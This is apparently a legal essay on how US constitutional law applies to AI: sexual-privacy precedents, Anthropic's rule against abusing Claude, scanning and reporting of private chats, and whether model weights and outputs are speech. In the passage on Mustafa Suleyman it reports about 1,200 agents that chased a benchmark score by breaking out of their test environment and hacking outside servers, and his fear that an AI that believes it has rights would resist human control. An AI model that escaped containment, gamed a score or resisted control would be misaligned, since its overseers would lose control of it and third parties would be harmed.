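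Kennedy noted that *Lawrence* did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution. He did not say how strictly courts should examine other laws about private sexual behaviour. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that the decision put every law based on morality in doubt, including obscenity law. A trial judge in Pennsylvania soon relied on *Lawrence* and *Stanley* to dismiss a federal obscenity case against the pornography company Extreme Associates. An appeals court reversed him in 2005 because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own obscenity decisions.

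Two other appeals courts disagreed about bans on selling sex toys. Alabama had made it a crime to sell devices designed mainly for sexual stimulation, but not to own or use them. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit refused to recognise a fundamental right to sexual privacy, so Alabama needed only a rational reason for its law. In *Williams v. Morgan* (2007) the same court held that public morality was such a reason. It distinguished *Lawrence* because that case concerned private conduct and Alabama was regulating commerce.

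A year later, in *Reliable Consultants v. Earle*, the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar Texas law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a ban on selling a device burdens the right to use it, just as a ban on selling contraceptives burdens the right to use them. Texas said it wanted to discourage solitary sex and sexual pleasure unrelated to procreation. The majority replied that *Lawrence* did not let the state enforce that kind of moral view about private conduct. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Alabama case and has never settled the conflict.

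A ban on erotic chatbots for adults that was based on moral disapproval could therefore fare differently in Alabama and Texas. The Fifth Circuit's approach in *Reliable Consultants* would protect AI users much better than *Stanley* does, because it treats a customer's right to use a device as a limit on the state's power to restrict sales. A chatbot provider could also claim free speech, which sellers of vibrators could not easily do. But the present Supreme Court may be less protective. When it overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it took a narrower view of rights that the Constitution does not mention. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should reconsider *Lawrence* too, though the majority said that its decision did not threaten other precedents.

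### Cruelty to a chatbot

A company can forbid private conduct without satisfying any of these tests. On October 8, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a new usage policy for its Claude models, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abuse of the models among its subjects. Since November 12, users may not engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behaviour" toward the models, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). The rule restricts conduct that has no human victim.

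Anthropic's rule against sustained, needless abuse of its models is narrow. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). The main sanction is that Claude ends the conversation, after which the user can start another. The policy does not explicitly mention banning anyone, as Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, though some headlines suggested that rude users would lose their accounts.

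Anthropic's underlying reason appears to be uncertainty about its models' moral status. The policy does not mention "model welfare", the idea that AI systems may have interests worth protecting, but the company has researched the subject since 2025 and says it does not know whether its models have moral status. If they might be able to suffer, a rule that barely burdens users may be a sensible precaution. Others defend the rule without assuming anything about consciousness. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services company, told the news agency AFP that these systems reflect what people put into them, and that this is "reason enough" for the rule.

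The justification for Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude depends on whether Claude can suffer. If it can, the rule prevents harm to someone else, which even Mill could accept as a reason. Otherwise, the rule either keeps users from becoming crueller or expresses disapproval of cruelty itself. Hart would want evidence that insulting software makes people treat humans worse, and Anthropic has not offered any. A state would therefore struggle to defend the same rule, but a company has less need to justify it because its customers can go elsewhere.

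Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the AI division at Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic, thinks the whole approach is dangerous. He made his case in September, before the ban, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). He objects mainly to Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training that describes the model's moral status as uncertain. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude to express doubt about its moral status and then treats that doubt as a sign that Claude might have moral status. He also thinks consciousness probably requires a living body. Most importantly, he fears that a very capable system that believes it has rights will resist human control. In a later interview about the welfare policy, reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, he said Microsoft would not do the same "while I'm around".

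His point about circular reasoning is sound, but it shows only that Claude's remarks about itself are poor evidence, not that Claude has no experiences. He says flatly that AI is not conscious but concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

The argument about control is more serious, but his main example supports only part of it. He describes how about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise a benchmark score, broke out of their test environment and hacked outside servers. This shows how hard capable systems are to control. But he attributes the agents' behaviour to the pursuit of a score, not to any belief about their rights, so the example does not show that concern for model welfare makes them harder to control.

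The objection also applies more to how Anthropic trains Claude than to what it forbids users to do. A provider could ban cruelty and use a separate filter to end abusive conversations without telling the model that it might be conscious. Anthropic instead lets Claude end such conversations itself, which gives the model a limited ability to refuse users.

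## Can a rule on private use be enforced without watching private conversations?

Police can enforce a ban on private use without reading everyone's conversations, but they will catch only people who come to their attention in some other way. For example, a user may share the result, someone may inform on the user, or police may seize a device for another reason. The alternative is for the provider to scan what all its customers type and report what it finds.

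### How private use comes to light

The possession charge against Steven Anderegg began with images he allegedly sent over Instagram. Officers searched his devices only later and found evidence of the prompts he had used, according to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*.

Other recent cases also started with sharing. Adam Blocker was sharing files through Dropbox, and Richard Brillhart of Florida was using email accounts that sent abuse images. These examples cannot show how often people make or keep such material without sharing it, because hardly anyone finds out when they do.

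Police sometimes come across private AI use while investigating something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which officers seized a suspect's phone and found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. In a child exploitation case, a suspect told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Prosecutors knew only his online username, so in September 2025 they obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that question, which was harmless but unusual enough to single him out.

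Informants produce far fewer reports than companies do. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, received 21.3 million of them, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent 170,193, less than 1 percent, and online companies sent the rest. The public's reports may be more useful on average, since over 5,700 came directly from victims, while companies often report many copies of the same picture.

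### Does a company that scans act for the police?

Federal law requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. Since 2024 they must also report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children. They do not have to look for any of it. The duty does not cover a fake nude of an adult colleague, an obscene story or a question about viruses.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant. It does not bind private companies. Police may also repeat a company's search without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing significant that the company had not already learned.

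That rule decided Brillhart's appeal in July 2026. *United States v. Richard Edward Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026) explains that Google's software calculates a hash, a string of characters that serves as a file's fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that Google's reviewers have already identified as abuse. If two hashes match, the files are the same, and Google sends the file to NCMEC, which forwards it to the police. An officer opened one of Brillhart's files without a warrant, although nobody at Google had looked at his copy. Newsom held that this was lawful because a Google employee had once viewed an identical file. Two other federal appeals courts agree and three do not, according to the legal blog post *CA11*.

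Hash matching finds only copies of known pictures, so it can't identify a newly generated image or a new conversation. To check those, a provider has to use software that guesses what the content is, or employees who read it. Newsom's reasoning may not cover a guess by software, because no person would have seen the same content before. A company that wants its reports to hold up in court therefore has a reason to have employees read more private chats.

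Blocker claimed that Dropbox had acted for the government because it had promised to tell NCMEC about abuse images and had received detection software in return. In May 2026, Easterbrook (2026) doubted in *United States v. Adam Blocker* that this was enough. Courts treat FedEx's searches as private even though it routinely tells drug agents what it finds in parcels. Dropbox also had a business reason to look, since customers might leave a service that distributes such material. But the Seventh Circuit did not decide the point. It also assumed, without deciding, that NCMEC is part of the government, a question on which other appeals courts disagree.

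The judges ruled against Blocker because he had accepted Dropbox's terms of service, which let the company inspect files for illegal use and disclose its findings for certain purposes. Three other appeals courts have held that similar terms are not enough, partly because those terms state only that a company *may* look. Easterbrook replied that "You may search my house" authorises a search whether or not the police promise to carry one out.

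The comparison is not very convincing. Someone who says that to a police officer expects a search and can refuse it, while a Dropbox customer must accept the terms or go without the service, and Easterbrook himself acknowledged that few people study such contracts. If his view prevails, a chatbot company could obtain its users' consent to a search before they type anything. But winning on this point does not always help a defendant. *United States v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), one of the decisions on the other side, affirmed the judgment against Lowers.

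### Is a chat as private as a home?

Eight weeks after *Blocker*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthened the privacy of data on companies' servers. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene, which led them to Okello Chatrie. Six justices agreed that getting his location records from Google was a search, but they left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

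The government had relied on the **third-party doctrine**, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. Justice Elena Kagan refused to apply it to people who were "just" doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

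A chat log is much more like an email than a bank record. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) therefore argues that police should need a warrant to obtain chat logs, combining *Chatrie* with a 2010 appeals court decision that protected the content of emails. The argument seems right, but *Chatrie* concerned location data, and the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on chatbot histories as of May 2026. Fallon also notes that Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches.

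Even a warrant requirement would give a chat only part of the protection that Robert Stanley had for his films. The Fourth Amendment governs how police obtain evidence, and with a warrant they can read a chat just as they can search a house. *Stanley* limits what the state may punish people for possessing at home, and a file on a company's server is outside the home. *Chatrie* involved a demand from the police, so it does not stop a provider from reading its customers' chats. Courts have not yet decided how it applies to companies that voluntarily report what they find, as Dropbox did.

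### What AI companies read and report

At OpenAI, software flags an account, and employees then decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The company described this process in a letter to Canada's AI minister in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 it had banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who police say killed eight people in the town eight months later. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees had reviewed her posts about gun violence. They did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

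OpenAI later said that it would have reported the account under its new rules. According to The Decoder, it promised more flexible criteria for sharing account data and direct lines to the Canadian police. In an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company had said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

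The Logic reported that the Canadian government considered making such reports compulsory. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a general duty to act responsibly, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). In the Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* adds that companies would report too much to protect themselves. It also points out that police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats.

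That last fact could support either side. Police who knew about the guns might have made better use of a warning than OpenAI's employees did. But to act on it, they would first have had to notice it among all the other warnings such a law would produce.

Reading and reporting also depend on how long companies keep chats. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag a violation. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. The court later scaled back the order, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that lawyers could still demand the chats already saved.

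### What 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The increase looks like an explosion of AI-generated abuse images, but most of it was something else. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total:

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
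| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| An AI link, but too little detail to tell what happened | 133,000+ |
| A user trying to generate abuse images with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI abuse images | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

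NCMEC does not say how many of these reports led to an investigation. About 182,000, or one in eight, concerned users who possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse images. At most, roughly that many reports could have helped the police find such a user, and some of those may have lacked details too. They also show that providers can detect an attempt to make an image before anyone shares it.

Amazon's reports came from scanning data it had collected to train AI models. None of the 380,000 it filed in the first half of 2025 involved an AI-generated image, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches so that it would miss nothing, and admitted that this produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the pictures were probably not abuse images. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high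 volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which a company could tick whether it was reporting a new fake image, an old photograph in training data or a typed request. For six months, journalists and senators cited the resulting figures as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

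### A billion messages a day

When unlawful messages are rare, even an accurate scanner flags mostly lawful ones. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion messages a day, and one in a million is unlawful. The provider uses a classifier, a program that sorts messages by their likely content. It catches 99 percent of unlawful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of lawful ones.

| | Unlawful messages | Lawful messages |
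|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 |

The provider would flag about a million messages a day, and only one in a thousand of those would be unlawful. Spending a minute reading each flagged message would take about 2,100 employees working eight-hour shifts. If the provider instead sent them all to the police, officers would have to do the same reading.

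The rate of false alarms would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half the flags to be correct. A second check with the same error rates could achieve that if it made its mistakes independently, leaving about 980 unlawful messages and 1,000 lawful ones flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because if one program flags a novelist's murder scene by mistake, another probably will too. The provider could also flag only the most obvious cases, but then it would miss more unlawful messages.

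These numbers are invented, and the true share of unlawful messages is unknown. Providers can judge a whole account instead of a single message, which should reduce errors. Strict matching against known abuse images makes far fewer errors, so the problem is worst for the uses that are hardest to define, such as planning violence or writing something obscene.

### What people stop asking

Scanning can also affect people it never flags. EFF, the digital rights group, argues that without privacy protections people would hesitate to use chatbots to learn, express themselves or seek help. The best evidence on this comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet data the US government was collecting.

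Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), studied monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles, such as those on car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. He tested whether the trend changed in June 2013, when the press began reporting Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance. Views had been rising until then, but they dropped by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and kept falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

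Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017). They used Google search data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners, and asked people to rate how likely each search term was to embarrass them or get them into trouble with the government. Searches for the most sensitive terms fell by a few percent. Some of the decline was in health searches, which no government had threatened to punish.

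Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change, especially for terrorism. They also cannot show who stopped looking. A few of those people may have been planning an attack, but there are far too few terrorists to explain a drop that large.

Writers reported similar effects. In a 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers by the free speech group PEN America, 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The figure is self-reported, and members of a free speech group may worry about surveillance more than most people.

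None of these studies involved chatbots. The effect could be larger there, because people tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box, or smaller, because many users already assume that the company can read their chats. A researcher could test this by telling a random group of users that employees may review their conversations, then comparing what they ask with what other users ask.

### Models on the user's own computer

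A provider cannot scan conversations with a model that runs entirely on someone else's machine. Similarly, Google moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in Chatrie's case. As open-weight models spread, more people can keep their AI conversations on their own machines.

A legislature could try to require scanning software on the computer itself. In 2021 Apple announced a limited version, which would have checked photos on iPhones against known abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud. It dropped the plan after privacy groups objected. Apple controls the iPhone's software, but a person who can install an image generator on a laptop can usually remove a scanner from it. A legal requirement to scan would also make the search look much more like the government's own, since Easterbrook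 relied partly on Dropbox being free not to search.

Without watching private conversations, police would have to find violations through material that users share, informants or seized devices. Anderegg's laptop held his prompts, so running a model on one's own computer can leave plenty of evidence once police have a lawful reason to search it. But that reason will usually be another suspected crime, which prosecutors could charge whether or not the law also banned the private use.

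## Are AI models and their outputs speech?

American courts have not resolved whether the First Amendment covers AI models or their outputs. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's answers left the question open, and the parties then settled.

How closely a court examines an AI rule depends on whether the rule restricts speech. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from explaining how to make a virus spread more easily between people. If the explanation isn't speech, the state needs only a rational reason for the law, which almost any safety measure has. If it is speech, the law restricts it because of its subject, so the law would normally have to pass strict scrutiny. A court could also treat the chatbot as a tool that helps people speak and apply something like intermediate scrutiny.

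The same question comes up in private lawsuits. A court uses government power when it orders a company to pay damages for what its chatbot wrote, so the First Amendment limits such orders too.

Four different things might have protection:

- **Source code** is the set of instructions that programmers write to train and run a model.
- **Weights** are the numbers that training produces, which together make up the model.
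- **Outputs** are the text, pictures and sounds that the model generates.
- **The user's right** to make and receive outputs belongs to a human being, so it doesn't depend on whether a model can speak.

### Code that people read and code that only runs

The oldest of these disputes is about source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work, but export rules restricted this. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for the export rules, but it sent the case back without deciding whether they passed.

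In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted online a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and a federal law banned trafficking in such programs. The Second Circuit asked whom the programmer was addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech, but code that one programmer shows another can be, even if it is machine-readable object code. The defendant still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not anything the program expressed.

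People often cite these cases, along with the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, for the idea that all code is speech. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected that idea for the Third Circuit. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to send an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that can program a printer to make one.

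Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only if the use that a law burdens involves communicating ideas, so "purely functional code" gets no coverage. She borrowed an example from law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free speech right to do it. She also rejected the comparison between code and sheet music because a score can't carry out a task just by existing.

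Judges in the Third Circuit must now decide whether code is speech by looking at the facts of each case. They consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything.

The panel never applied this test to the gun files. The company's complaint listed file formats without explaining what most of them did, and some of the files were plain text about gun laws, which the statute doesn't restrict. The company lost because it had refused the trial judge's invitation to add details. The decision therefore doesn't establish that files for printing guns fall outside the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good for technology companies, because they can now win protection in the Third Circuit if they show that their code is expressive.

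The Supreme Court may take up the issue. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and the petition is still pending, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

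### Do weights express anything?

The code that engineers write to train a model fits *Junger* well, since other engineers read it and learn from it. Weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that an automated process has adjusted, and nobody can learn an idea by reading them.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue in the legal publication Lawfare that weights are almost never human expression. Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also in Lawfare. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. He would usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on algorithms. But he argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech, and that somebody chose what went into it. A model trained only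 on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive.

Paradis also doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the etchings on a music CD either, and a CD still contains speech.

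The CD is a weak comparison because it plays back a recording that somebody chose, while weights don't play back anything in particular. His argument about choosing the texts is better, especially for a small model that someone trained to express an outlook. It is weaker for a general model whose developer gathered text on every subject so that the model could answer anything.

Under Krause's test, whether a file of model weights counts as speech might depend on who uses it and how. A firm that downloads weights to run a customer service bot is using them like a machine. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can check a result, or study how a model represents a falsehood, is communicating. A court would have to ask which of these uses a law burdens.

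Even if weights are speech, rules on them don't automatically face strict scrutiny. A city can limit the volume of a concert under intermediate scrutiny because the limit is the same whatever the band plays. Similarly, a rule that covers every model above a compute threshold applies regardless of what the training texts said, and the *Corley* judges used intermediate scrutiny on code they accepted as speech. Paradis argues, however, that rules on a model's size resemble rules on the resolution of an image and should face strict scrutiny. Paradis has a much stronger case against a rule like China's, which requires AI systems to follow "socialist core values".

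A duty to test models for knowledge of dangerous viruses is somewhere in between. The government would say the rule is about what the model can help someone do, as with the DVD program. The developer would reply that a model helps by explaining things, so the rule is about information on a particular subject. *Corley* doesn't settle this, because the program in that case unlocked the disc by itself, whereas a person has to read a chatbot's explanation and act on it.

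### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

People can understand a chatbot's answer without running it through a machine, so the dispute about outputs is whether a speaker with constitutional rights is behind them. In the 2024 article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib considers each possible speaker and rejects them all.

The model has no constitutional rights. Its developers aren't the speakers, since they build it to produce almost any statement, including ones they have never thought about or would reject, and they can't predict its answer to a new question. Salib compares them to parents, who don't speak through their children. Users aren't the speakers either. They ask a question to get something they didn't already have, and a person who asks a friend for advice hasn't written the friend's reply. The company that owns the model can't be the speaker,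 since corporations have speech rights only to protect the people behind them, and none of those people said anything.

Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks safety laws have to limit dangerous outputs broadly and well before any harm occurs. He worries that strict scrutiny would make this difficult if outputs were protected speech. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) might also make it difficult, because it lets the government punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

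Salib's argument works best for a short factual question. It works less well when a woman spends an evening directing a story about two widowed neighbours, rejecting drafts and rewriting the dialogue, because much of the result is hers. Salib notes that Cass Sunstein, another law professor, would treat outputs as the user's speech, and that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think they are often the speech of the AI's creators.

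In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that developers are speakers too, because they select training data, set goals for the model's behaviour and decide what it will refuse. He compares this to the editorial control of a newspaper or a parade. Developers now shape their models' character deliberately, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution, so Salib's comparison with parents understates their influence. But a newspaper editor can read an article before it appears, while nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does. The company can therefore more plausibly claim the chatbot's refusals and general tone as its own expression than any particular sentence in an answer.

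Barthold works for TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most current proposals to regulate what models say. He warns that if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI, "all bets are off", and a government could order chatbots not to discuss Gaza or the horrors of slavery. This overstates what Salib proposes. Salib would still protect users as listeners, and would protect AI as a tool for producing speech, only less strictly. The Supreme Court has held that even when the government regulates unprotected speech, it generally can't single out viewpoints it dislikes. Still, Barthold has reason to worry about a weaker test, because a hostile official could describe a political restriction as a safety measure, and judges applying that test would be more likely to accept the explanation.

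### The right to receive information

Barthold's best argument relies on the rights of readers, so it doesn't require a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people tell the post office if they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though foreign governments had no such rights. Similarly, users could have a right to read a model's output even if the model has no rights.

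*Stanley* relied partly on the right to receive information and ideas. *Reidel* later held that *Stanley* gave nobody a right to sell obscene material, but that was because the material was obscene, and most of what people ask chatbots for isn't obscene. People who want lawful answers from a chatbot are therefore more like the readers in *Lamont*, who could challenge a restriction on how the material reached them.

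Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks courts protect them less when the speaker has none. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) gives him some support. The government refused to let a Belgian Marxist into the country, though American professors wanted to hear him in person. The Court agreed that the refusal affected the professors' right to hear him, but upheld it because the government had given a legitimate reason. But the case involved control of the border, where courts give the government unusual freedom. A chatbot on an American company's servers seems closer to the mail in *Lamont*.

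### *Garcia* and the suits that followed

The right to receive information was the main defence in the first major chatbot injury case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate committee that the chatbots had groomed him sexually and that one had urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

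Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. Courts had similarly let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men who weren't allowed to buy its beer.

But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that games are protected because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, and that the company hadn't explained why words from a language model do the same. She also quoted a separate opinion from *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves it to an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made any human choice about what to express.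 Barrett only raised the question, and her opinion isn't binding.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls Conway's doubt that the output is speech plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks she should have asked who was speaking. He suspects the defendants avoided this question on purpose, since a company that claims to be the speaker may be easier to sue for defamation. He is also uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was a boy allegedly addicted to the output.

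Conway also let the product liability claims proceed, but only for defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not for ideas expressed in it. Goldman thinks this distinction is an illusion, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction seems workable for some features, since a jury doesn't need to read any conversations to decide whether an app should have checked ages. But to decide whether a chatbot was too affectionate, a jury would have to judge what it said. Goldman added that the First Amendment barred mandatory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld them for pornography sites in *Paxton*, though it has not done so for chatbots.

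The free speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that whether the First Amendment protects AI output matters greatly for free speech because people now use AI so widely to communicate and find information. The companies settled instead. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) adds that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, and she never reached a final view on whether the output was speech.

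Courts could answer the question in other cases. A widow is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The following month she argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

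Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to copy the complaint and legislators to treat it as a list of things to ban. Three more suits against OpenAI have just begun in a San Francisco state court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, announced them on October 16, 2026.

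Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems, as described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The act would answer Character.AI's argument that it sells a service, not a product. The constitutional argument would remain because, as Barthold points out, books and films are products too.

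### Which rules leave the user free to read?

If users have a right to receive outputs, that right weighs most heavily against laws that keep adults from getting answers on a subject, whether they punish the user for asking or the provider for replying. TechFreedom includes broad bans on AI expert advice in this group, along with bans on companion chatbots for minors. Children have some rights too, though weaker ones than adults. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games.

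The right is a much weaker objection to a use-based rule about what somebody does to other people with an output. A spammer may be entitled to read a fake product review but not to post it as a real customer's. New Jersey's ban on printing guns without a licence leaves people free to read about guns, and the First Amendment dispute in *Defense Distributed* concerned only the ban on distributing the files. A use-based rule on private use lacks this advantage because it forbids making or receiving the output.

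Some rules for AI tools, such as break reminders, crisis procedures and perhaps age checks, still let an adult get an answer, while a list of forbidden topics does not. States therefore have a reason to present their laws as regulating conduct, as Minnesota does with its nudification law.

A capability rule that makes developers test their models and report the results takes nothing away from users. If a rule instead makes developers remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from their models, a biology student could argue that the state has cut off information she has a right to receive. The state could answer that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest and that she still has her textbooks. That answer would be convincing if the developer had to remove only a few laboratory methods, but much less convincing if the model could no longer teach virology.

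## Can the law ban a tool for what it can do?

A ban on a tool also affects people who would have used it lawfully. In American copyright law, courts usually protect the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses, but Congress has banned tools for breaking digital locks even if the buyer has a good reason to want one. Minnesota's nudification law works more like the ban on lock-breaking tools, and xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, has sued to block it.

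### Video recorders and digital locks

Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered lawful. The Court held that Sony could sell the recorders because they were capable of substantial lawful uses, whether or not these outnumbered the unlawful ones.

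Later cases depended on what the seller intended. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that companies offering file-sharing software could be liable if they had promoted it as a way to infringe copyright. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies had sued an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for the provider because knowing about the piracy did not make it liable. The companies had to show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

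These rulings interpret copyright law, so they do not stop a legislature from setting a stricter rule for fake nudes. They also fit AI image tools imperfectly. Sony lost contact with each recorder once it sold it, and Cox only carried its customers' data. xAI receives every request and generates the picture on its own servers, so it can refuse individual requests.

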